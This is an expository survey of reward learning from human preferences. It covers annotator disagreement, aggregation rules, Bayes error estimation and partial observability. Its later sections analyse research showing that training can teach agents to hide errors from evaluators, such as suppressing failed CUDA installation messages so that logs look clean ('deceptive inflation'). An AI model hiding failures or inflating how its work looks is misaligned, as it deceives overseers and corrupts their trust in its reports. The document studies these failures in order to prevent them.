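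*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues more broadly, from psychology, that people often construct preferences while answering rather than just report them. The main evidence is that equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each separately. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ordering depends on the procedure. A developer who collects choices could get the opposite target from one who collects ratings from the same people. Those people might agree closely under each procedure, so a low Bayes error doesn't show that they have settled preferences.

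It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete outputs can be easier than answering an abstract policy question. They expect more trouble with judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They think constructed preferences can still be worth learning from. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably reflect that.

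### What "irreducible" depends on

When evaluators have stable but opposite preferences, knowing who is choosing can bring the Bayes error down from 50% to zero. But an even split can also come from people for whom identity would not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish the following cases:

| What lies behind a 50/50 split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice | Share answering "no preference" if allowed | Bayes error without identity | Bayes error with identity |
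|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Two changes to data collection separate differences between people from unsettled preferences. Asking the same people the same question again shows how much of the disagreement is stable. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves is exactly half the variance between people's average choices. Offering a "no preference" option shows how many people were choosing at random.

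Uneven splits are ambiguous too. A 60/40 split could mean that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. It could also mean that 20% prefer A and the other 80% don't care and pick at random, so half of them choose A. Training a chatbot to produce A disappoints 40% of people in the first case and nobody in the second.

The repeated labels have to be fresh judgments, because someone who remembers their earlier choice and repeats it will seem more settled than they are. Repeated labels also can't distinguish a stable preference from a stable interpretation of the criterion. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test.

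Irreducible error therefore depends on the allowed answers as well as on the inputs. In the bottom row of the table, a "no preference" button would remove the Bayes error, because everyone would predictably press it.

### Pooled choices become a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing or which criterion they have in mind. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices will give this information a low score. That saves most users a little time, but low-income students could miss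 aid they need to afford college.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 5 units, and everyone reliably chooses what they prefer. A gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it higher. But B has the higher average utility, by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units

The assumption that people choose reliably matters here. If each person followed the Bradley-Terry model, the 60% who prefer A by 1 unit would choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B by 5 units would choose B more than 99% of the time. A's share would fall to 44%, so B would get most of the votes. Inconsistent choices therefore carry information about how much people care, but only while their preferences are weak. If the 60% preferred A by 3 units, A would get between 57% and 58% of the votes whether the others preferred B by 4 units or by 10, even though A is slightly better on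 average when the others prefer B by 4 units and B is much better when they prefer it by 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people reliably choose what they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any continuous relationship between an output's utility and the chance that a person chooses it.

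The standard method ranks outputs by their Borda counts, named after a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the outputs it might be compared with. With two outputs, the majority's favourite always ranks first, but with three or more it can lose. Suppose 51% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 51 to 49. B loses to A but beats C every time, so it wins 74.5% of its comparisons on average, against 51% for A. If developers compare every pair equally often, the reward model will score B highest, even if the 51% care so much about A that it has the highest average utility.

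The Borda count also favors compromise options. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count.

The order can also depend on which outputs developers include. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two outputs are nearly tied, and raising a third output's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses their order. To test whether this could happen with realistic preferences, they estimated the utilities of different groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. These are only cases where the problem could arise,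 because they calculated the rankings from a model of choice and did not train reward models on the surveys.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, a reward model trained on pooled feedback still ranks outputs correctly by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between outputs and follow the same distribution for each. Random errors of judgment might meet this condition, but preferences about Pell Grant information don't, because people disagree far more about it than about most other advice.

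Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement. Averaging can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but regard the choice as a social and political one. People who reject a single target behind the labels therefore still have to decide how to combine what different people want.

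### Telling the average from the spread

A reward model could predict a range of utilities for each output instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety training. A model that predicted a mean and a variance preferred the harmful response for 20% when the researchers scored responses by the low end of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

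This model assumes that each output's utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone can't identify both r and s. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes none of the probabilities. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76/24 split, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

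This ambiguity alone is harmless for many purposes, because it doesn't change which response has the highest mean. But people only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could be different for every prompt. We then can't tell from the estimated spreads which prompts divide people most. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations from a single split in preferences, which it can only do by using patterns across prompts.

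The proposed remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. If the thresholds are t₁ and t₂, and shares q₁ and q₂ of people say yes, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = t₁ + s × z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Put the thresholds at 0 and 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison would split 50/50 and show no difference between them.

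The remedy assumes a normal distribution, which would describe two opposed camps poorly. It also requires "acceptable" to mean the same thing to everyone, so differing interpretations could distort the result. Even a correct estimate of the spread would combine differences between people with each person's inconsistency. The experiments used anchor labels generated from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so they don't show how well people would answer these questions.

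### What one label per person can reveal

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows why developers cannot discover groups of evaluators from labels alone when each person makes a single two-way choice. Suppose half of the population values certain features of a response, such as length or formality, and the other half dislikes them exactly as much. Every comparison then splits 50/50, however strong the preferences are, so the labels look just like coin flips even with infinitely many people.

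Asking each person to choose one of three responses can help distinguish differing preferences from random choice. Suppose half of the people prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones. If they compare a short, a medium and a long answer two at a time, every vote is evenly split. But when they choose from all three, nobody picks the medium one, whereas people choosing at random would pick it a third of the time.

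Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from economics under which three-way choices identify the full distribution of preferences, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features, these features vary enough across responses, and a person's type doesn't affect which responses they see. In a simulation with two exactly opposed personality types, a method that looked for groups predicted people's choices with 58% accuracy from three-way choices, and with 52% and 55% accuracy from two-way choices. A version that knew everyone's type reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices improved accuracy but left most of the gap.

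Without assumptions like these, three-way choices may not be enough. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) describes a population in which half the people rank four items a, b, c, d and the other half rank them b, a, d, c. A population split evenly between a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d gives the same distribution of answers to every question about two or three of the items. Known features help because they connect people's choices about different outputs.

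Another option is to link several labels to the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise choices identify the weight a person gives each feature, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which could be very large for a realistic reward model. Shirali and colleagues need only two labels per person for an approximate correction, because the correlation between one person's choices indicates how much preferences vary across the population.

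They also studied the case where every type of person labels every comparison. They prove that if a chatbot is trained directly on the labels and there are more than three types, any training objective guaranteed to find the best average result must discard all comparisons on which the types disagree. Developers can keep those comparisons by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires knowing everyone's type.

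### How much a richer noise model can absorb

Defenders of the standard approach can accept much of this and add terms to the reward model for each evaluator's preferences and carelessness, along with adjustments for particular prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest reply to their position. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) offers some support from a toy example with two annotators, in which a model with the correct description of their behaviour recovered each one's preferences without knowing who had given which label. With real evaluators, though, the developer doesn't have the correct description in advance.

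The reply works best against the claim that people have stable but different preferences. With enough labels linked to individual annotators, a reward model with person-level terms can learn those preferences and reduce the Bayes error. The developer must still decide whose preferences a shared chatbot should follow, but can see which preferences there are to combine.

When annotators read the criterion differently, personalising the model improves its predictions but doesn't show why they disagree. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" makes the same choices as someone who understands the instructions and values comfort above all, so a personalised model would predict both correctly. The developer would want to correct the first person's reading but respect the second person's preference, and can only tell them apart by asking why they chose as they did.

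The reply is weakest where people have no settled preference. A model can learn that someone's choices are unpredictable and give them less weight, but it can't tell from forced choices whether that person is torn between two good responses or doesn't care about either. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, since less consistent annotators in one dataset also rated prompts as less harmful. This argument is less convincing because random ratings average out near the middle of the scale, so carelessness alone would produce the same pattern if most of the prompts were clearly harmful. A model with person-level terms could also allow for it. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with, because even if a model learned exactly how choices change with the wording or order of the responses, the developer would still have to decide which wording and order should count.

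## The case that labels omit what evaluators could not see

A reward model with a separate term for each evaluator can learn how their choices differ. Those terms don't help when every evaluator looks at the same incomplete record and draws the same wrong conclusion, as with the backup scripts. Such shared mistakes are easy to make because evaluators who use the same interface all miss whatever it leaves out.

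Most of the theory on this problem assumes unlimited labels, so that nobody can blame a small sample for whatever remains undetermined.

### What labels determine when nothing is hidden

Skalse and colleagues study AI systems that act in steps, such as an agent running commands on a computer. A trajectory is the full sequence of what happened, and its return is the sum of the rewards for each step, usually with later steps counting for less. In the simplest case, evaluators see both trajectories completely and choose between them by a logistic rule:

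P(trajectory 1 preferred to trajectory 2) = sigmoid(β × (G(1) − G(2)))

Here G is the return and β measures how reliably evaluators pick the better trajectory. With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to whole trajectories.

With unlimited labels, a learner knows each of these probabilities exactly and can convert it into the difference in return between the two trajectories. Comparing every trajectory with the same reference trajectory then gives all the returns up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

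The rewards for individual steps remain partly undetermined, but mostly in ways that don't matter. Suppose an agent downloads, installs and tests a program, and only the test earns a reward, of 10. Rewards of 3, 3 and 4 give the same total. The change is harmless as long as an agent that quits early has to pay back what it received in advance, so that downloading the program and then quitting earns 3 and costs 3. Researchers call this potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to every state, here 3 to "downloaded" and 6 to "installed", and changes the reward for each step to

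new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay (1 in this example). The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, apart from a constant.

Labels also don't determine the rewards for events that can't happen in the training environment. This is harmless until someone uses the reward function in an environment where those events can happen. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments allow very different situations, the learned rewards in the new one depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

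They also stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of evaluators' mistakes. If evaluators always chose the better trajectory, their labels would give only the order of the returns, which is not enough for an agent facing uncertain outcomes. For example, outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, but an even chance of the best or worst outcome is better than getting the middle one for certain only in the first case. Under the logistic rule, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are, so noisy labels determine more about the returns than perfect ones would.

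### Choosing by what probably happened

Lang and colleagues keep the logistic rule but let evaluators see only part of what happened. In an invented example that illustrates their analysis, a user asks an assistant to install software, and an evaluator reads the log afterwards. If the assistant skipped the installation, the log shows this. If the log is clean, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the errors.

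Lang and colleagues collect such beliefs in a matrix B, which has a row for each thing the evaluator might see and a column for each thing that might have happened:

| | Installed properly | Errors hidden | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Log reporting a skip | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator also has values G for what might have happened, say 5 for a proper installation and 0 for each of the others. These are the values they would use if they knew the facts. Since they don't, they work with an average weighted by their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues write as B · G. For the clean log it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and for the log reporting a skip it is 0. If o and o′ are two things the evaluator might see, the choice rule becomes

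P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β × ((B · G)(o) − (B · G)(o′)))

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the clean log with probability sigmoid(4), or about 98%.

Standard training ignores B and treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it values each trajectory by how it looks to the evaluator. A proper installation and a failed one with hidden errors both get a 4 because both produce a clean log. Lang and colleagues show that methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same problem.

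This can happen even if the evaluator's beliefs are accurate when the developer collects the labels. If 20% of clean logs conceal a failure at that point, the evaluator's 4 is correct on average. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if an evaluator knows exactly how a system behaves and reasons perfectly about what they see, the system's apparent and true values are equal on average. But training changes how the system behaves. If it learns to hide errors until 90% of clean logs conceal a failure, the average clean log is worth only 0.5, while the reward model still gives it a 4.

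### Looking good and proving it

Lang and colleagues describe two ways such training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better than the best possible system would, and evaluators overestimate it by more. In overjustification, the system gives up real value so that evaluators underestimate it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful.

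They assume that each event always produces the same observation. They then prove that a system that looks as good as possible but isn't the best must show at least one of these failures when compared with any best system that looks worse. Two examples show how this depends on the evaluators' level of suspicion.

In the graphics software example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for installing the drivers. It may then try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on graphics cards, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages when it runs the command, in which case a failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, evaluators can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error.

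Suppose the installation works half the time, and evaluators who see no mention of CUDA think a hidden failure is 50% likely. An open attempt is worth 3.5 on average. An attempt with suppressed errors is worth 3, but evaluators value it at 4.5, so standard training selects it. Training would stop favoring suppression only if evaluators were more than 83% sure that no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure. The general threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure, here 1.

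More suspicion from evaluators doesn't always help. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But if evaluators are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Standard training then favours an open attempt, which is worth −2.5, because evaluators don't suspect it of hiding anything. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard training doesn't produce the best behaviour at any level of suspicion.

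In the other example, the agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A normal NumPy installation reports only failures. The agent can make it report success too, but this produces a long log that evaluators don't want to read. If evaluators tend to assume that silence means success, the agent does best by skipping NumPy and letting them believe it was installed. If they doubt it, the agent produces the long log to convince them.

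### Different values behind the same labels

These failures come from ignoring B, so Lang and colleagues next ask what a learner could find out if it knew B exactly. In the invented case, it would know that a clean log means "80% installed properly, 20% errors hidden" to the evaluator. It would also know from the labels that the evaluator values this mixture at 4 more than a skipped installation. But many values are consistent with that:

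| Installed properly | Errors hidden | Skipped | Average for a clean log | Share choosing the clean log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 98% |

The labels are identical in every row, even though hiding errors is much worse than doing nothing in the top row and the best thing the assistant can do in the bottom row. The Bayes error is under 2%, but nobody can tell from the labels whether the evaluator minds hidden errors.

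Consecutive rows of the table differ by 1 for a proper installation and −4 for hidden errors. Weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, these differences cancel, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The set of all changes that a matrix B turns into zero is called its kernel, written ker B. Adding any change in ker B to the values leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Not every change in the kernel is possible, however, because the return of a trajectory has to be a sum of rewards for the states it passes through. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the operation that adds up these rewards, and im Γ (the "image" of Γ) for all the returns that it can produce. They prove that a return function G̃ fits the same labels as the true one exactly when

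G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant and ∩ means that G′ has to belong to both sets. This overlap is the return ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the returns up to a constant, as they do when evaluators see everything. Potential shaping changes the rewards for individual steps but not which behaviour is best, whereas a change in this overlap can make a different behaviour the best one.

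Random errors in what evaluators see don't necessarily cause this problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an action is worth either −1 or 2, and evaluators see a report of which action the system took. The report is wrong a third of the time. If both actions are equally common, a report of the better action has an average value of 1 and a report of the worse one has an average value of 0. Evaluators prefer the report of the better action 73% of the time, so the Bayes error is 27%. But the two reports mix the actions in different proportions, so a learner who knows B has two equations for two unknown values and can recover the difference of 3 exactly. The labels therefore determine everything that matters, even though the Bayes error is much higher than in the log example.

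A second, more suspicious evaluator could help in the log example for the same reason. Suppose they share the first evaluator's values but think that half of clean logs hide a failure. If hidden errors are worth 0 and a proper installation is worth 5, they value a clean log at 2.5 and choose it 92% of the time. If both are worth 4, they choose it 98% of the time. A learner that knew both evaluators' beliefs could tell these cases apart. But it would also have to know that the evaluators want the same thing, because an evaluator who was as trusting as the first but cared less about the software could also choose the clean log 92% of the time.

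### Why ambiguity remains in one installation and not the other

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Each kind of success has a total value of 11. If evaluators who see the message think the two are equally likely, their labels are just as consistent with values of 1 for success without suppression and 21 for success with it, because these also average 11. A learner that adopts those values will suppress errors, even if it has a perfect model of what evaluators believe.

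The NumPy example has a hidden event too, but the labels determine its value. Evaluators can't distinguish a silent success from an agent that installed Python and stopped. They can, however, clearly see three other outcomes:

- the agent does nothing, worth 0;
- it tries to install NumPy without Python and fails, worth −1;
- it installs Python, then tries to install NumPy and fails, worth 0.

Comparing the first two outcomes shows that a visible failure lowers the value by 1. Adding this 1 back to the third outcome's value shows that installing Python and stopping is worth 1. The only remaining unknown is the value of a silent success, which can be calculated from the evaluators' average for the ambiguous log. If they think silence means success 90% of the time, they value that log at 5.5, so a silent success is worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6. The calculation works because the same steps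 appear in several trajectories and have the same reward in each, which is the restriction that im Γ expresses.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples on a simulated evaluator. One learner ignored the evaluator's limited view, as standard training does, and the other knew B. The true average values below follow from the rewards in the examples:

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard learner | Learner that knows B | Best possible |
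|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors (3) | Suppresses errors (3) | 3.5 |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly (−2.5) | Stops after the drivers (1) | 1 |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Stops after Python (1) | Installs silently (3) | 3 |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Installs with a long log (2.5) | Installs silently (3) | 3 |

The learner that knew B found the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while the standard learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute the one failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The same ambiguity was present in the second row, so they attribute the success there to luck. The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be, because both learners received the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and no real people gave feedback.

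When ambiguity remains, giving the learner B can make things worse. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, two of which look the same to evaluators. Suppose the two lookalikes are worth 1 each and the third action is worth 2. A standard learner assigns the lookalikes their average value, 1, and correctly picks the third action. If evaluators consider the lookalikes equally likely, a learner given B may assign 5 to one and −3 to the other, which also fits all the labels. It then picks the action it valued at 5, which is actually worth 1. Such a learner needs a way to choose among the values that fit, perhaps a cautious one, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

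### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

A developer would have to find out what evaluators believe, and can't do so from the labels alone. An evaluator who is certain that a clean log means a proper installation, and values one at 4, makes the same choices as an evaluator who is 80% sure and values it at 5, or one who is 50% sure and values it at 8, provided that all three value hidden errors at 0. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner can't work out both a person's values and how they make choices without further assumptions.

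Developers could ask evaluators what they think happened, but Lang and colleagues expect this to be hard too. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. They do offer some reassurance. If the return ambiguity is zero and the learner's version of B is only slightly wrong, the returns it infers are only slightly wrong too:

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × size of G × Q

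Here ρ is an upper limit on the error in B, and Q depends on B and on which returns are possible. This guarantee holds only when ρ is small enough, and Q can be large.

The size of Q matters most when evaluators' beliefs are similar. Suppose again that a proper installation is worth 5 and hidden errors 0, and that two evaluators trust clean logs 80% and 50% of the time. If the learner mistakes the 50% for 60%, its estimates are moderately wrong: 5.5 for a proper installation and −2 for hidden errors. Now suppose the second evaluator's trust is 75% and the learner mistakes it for 79%. The error in B is smaller, but the estimates become 9 and −16. Because the two evaluators provide almost the same information, the learner has to infer the value of hidden errors from a tiny difference between them, which even a small mistake about their beliefs can greatly distort.

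The evaluators' choices also have to follow the logistic rule. Suppose two evaluators trust clean logs 80% and 50% of the time, and the learner is given these figures but doesn't account for the evaluators flipping a coin on 4% of comparisons. The coin flips lower the clean log's share from 98.2% to 96.3% for the first evaluator and from 92.4% to 90.7% for the second. The learner then estimates that hidden errors are worth about 0.7 more than skipping the installation, when the evaluators consider them equally bad. If evaluators see everything, a reward model that doesn't account for a few careless labels usually still ranks outputs correctly, but here it ranks hiding an error above skipping the installation.

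Lang and colleagues accept that people don't choose by this rule, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad. This is a good defence of their warnings about standard training. If a method fails with evaluators who average perfectly over their own beliefs, there is little reason to expect it to do better with less careful ones. But the same argument doesn't support the proposed remedy. Knowing B solves the NumPy example because the evaluators follow the rule exactly, and a developer can't count on real people to do that.

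### Describing beliefs by features

A more realistic account of beliefs comes from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that people think about an AI's behaviour in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct, instead of assigning probabilities to entire trajectories. The true value of a trajectory is then

sum over features of (true strength of the feature × how much the evaluator values it)

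and the evaluator's judgment uses the same formula with the strengths they believe in. This also covers evaluators who see everything but can't understand it, such as someone who reads every line of a proof and misses the error.

Suppose an evaluator values correctness at 5 and polish at 1. On easy proofs, they can tell whether the proof is correct, so they give 6 to polished correct proofs and 1 to polished wrong ones. These scores determine both values. The evaluator may later give 6 to a hard proof that is polished but wrong, because they believe it is correct. A learner with data on the evaluator's beliefs can attribute the 6 to that belief. If it also has data showing that the proof is wrong, it can calculate that the proof is worth only 1 by the evaluator's standards.

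If an evaluator believes that every polished proof is correct and every unpolished one is wrong, their judgments determine only the sum of the values they place on correctness and polish. Values of 5 for correctness and 1 for polish fit the judgments, but so do 0 and 6, and a learner that settles on the second pair will produce polished proofs that are wrong. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features can be formed by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations evaluators believe they have seen. They call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. Prior knowledge can also help, such as knowing that an evaluator values mirror-image situations equally.

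The learner needs information about which features each output really has, as well as how evaluators interpret the output. In the example of the hard proof, that includes the fact that the proof is wrong, which the evaluator couldn't find out. Belief modelling can therefore help developers whose AI systems have information that the evaluators lack, but only if the developers can extract it reliably. Lang and Forré also simplify the feedback by assuming, in most of their analysis, that evaluators can give a number for how good each output seems. They cover choices between outputs only in an appendix, for a special case.

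Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. A developer can use a different belief model as long as it covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the correct values. They suggest building one from large pretrained models, whose internal representations may contain the features people use. One reason for hope is that researchers already use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to translate those representations into features people can interpret, and the translation is linear, as their theorem requires. They haven't tested the proposal.

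A substitute belief model can't supply information that the feedback lacks, even if it covers the true belief model. If two sets of values fit the feedback under the true model, the substitute has to represent both, so it can't be complete either. A developer who makes the substitute more flexible to ensure it covers what people really believe also makes it harder to rule out wrong values.

### What more labels can buy

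All of this assumes unlimited feedback. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give guarantees for a limited number of labels. In their setting, nobody sees the true state of the environment directly. The learner estimates it from a history of observations and actions, using an approximate model of how the environment works, and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to people's choices. They prove that the error in the learned reward is at most the sum of three terms:

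- a statistical term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels;
- a mismatch term, which depends on how wrong the learner's estimates of the hidden state are;
- a term from regularisation, a standard technique that keeps the calculation stable when the data say little about some features.

Collecting four times as many labels halves the statistical term but doesn't directly reduce the other two. If ε is the average error in the learner's estimates of the hidden state, those two terms together are roughly proportional to √ε. Once the number of labels N reaches about 1/ε, up to constants that depend on the problem, the statistical term is no larger than the other two combined, and more labels barely improve the guarantee. The guarantee is an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may keep falling beyond that point.

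The guarantee also barely limits errors in features that the comparisons never vary. Zolnouri and Cayci give more weight to errors in a feature's value when the feature differs a lot between the trajectories people compared. If every pair of trajectories is equal in some feature, the learner could get that feature's value completely wrong and still satisfy the guarantee, because the regularisation term is large enough to allow for the error.

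Their proof also needs the environment to "forget" its past quickly, so that errors in the learner's estimates don't build up. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of what happens next from any two states after the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the distributions of what someone observes in any two states. Both lie between 0 and 1. The condition is

(1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

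If observations distinguish some states almost perfectly, κ_Φ is close to 0 and κ_P must be above about 0.75. Much computer work fails this condition. For example, whether a file exists now largely determines whether it exists a moment later, so κ_P is close to 0. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to correct beliefs, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner with an exact model of the environment would assign to the hidden states. In their analysis, only the learner has mistaken beliefs. The assumption that evaluators' beliefs are correct matters most when a clean log fools them. It fails if training has raised the share of clean logs that conceal a failure to 90% and an evaluator still thinks it is 20%. The guarantee then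 no longer applies, no matter how many labels the developer collects or how accurately the learner models the environment.

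## How accurate Bayes error estimates are with few labels

Hidden information would limit reward models even if developers had unlimited labels. In practice, developers often have only one label per comparison, and sometimes three or five, which may be too few to estimate the Bayes error accurately enough to act on.

The closer a reward model's error is to the lowest possible error, the more accurate the estimate of that minimum has to be. Suppose a developer knows only that the minimum is between 18% and 30%. A model that mispredicts 40% of fresh labels has room to improve, because its error is at least 10 points above the minimum. But if the model mispredicts 31%, the developer can't tell whether much improvement is possible, because the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points.

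### Borrowing votes from similar comparisons

A single label can't show whether people disagree about a comparison, so the nearest-neighbour method uses the label on the most similar other comparison as a second vote. It represents each comparison as a list of numbers, finds the closest other comparison in the dataset and checks whether the two labels differ. The nearest-neighbour error, R, is the share of comparisons whose label differs from that of their nearest neighbour.

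With unlimited data, the closest comparison would be so similar that it had the same soft label η. Two labels drawn from the same η differ with probability 2η(1 − η), so R would be the average of this quantity. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, under mild conditions, the Bayes error then lies between

(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2  and  R

If R is 30%, the lower bound is (1 − √0.4) / 2, or about 18%. The agreement rate between two evaluators gives the same bounds, because the neighbour's label takes the place of the second evaluator's. So even an unlimited number of single labels, used this way, gives no tighter bounds than two votes per comparison would.

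Using more neighbours narrows the range of possible Bayes errors. *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a formula for how far the error of a majority vote among k neighbours can exceed the Bayes error with unlimited data. For 25 neighbours the excess is at most 9.4% of the Bayes error, so an error of 30% would mean a Bayes error of at least 27%. But all 25 neighbours then have to be nearly identical to the comparison being judged, which takes far more data.

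In a real dataset, neighbours are only roughly similar, which usually raises the estimate. In the extreme case, neighbours are unrelated and their labels differ half the time, so R and both bounds are 50% even if evaluators agree unanimously on every comparison. A milder mismatch that raises R from 30% to 40% raises the lower bound from 18% to 28%. With limited data, the lower bound can therefore exceed the true Bayes error.

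Other methods measure how much the two labels overlap across the whole dataset. Divergence estimators measure how different the two groups of items are. One, based on the generalised Henze-Penrose divergence, links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between items with different labels. Few such links mean little overlap and a low Bayes error. Density estimators place a small bump on every item, add up the bumps for each label, and use the totals to estimate how likely each label is at any point. Because every item sits under the peak of its own bump, its own label can look much too likely and the Bayes error much too low.

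### What embeddings add and lose

All these methods need a measure of distance, and raw text doesn't have an obvious one. Developers can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model produces for a text, with similar lists for similar texts. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, give a theorem on what this does to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Up to constants, its error exceeds the Bayes error by at most the sum of

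1/√k,  L × (k/n)^(1/d)  and  δ^(1/4)

Here k is the number of neighbours, n the number of items and d the number of embedding dimensions. L measures how sharply a predictor's output can change between nearby points, and δ is that predictor's mean squared error in estimating the soft labels from the embedding.

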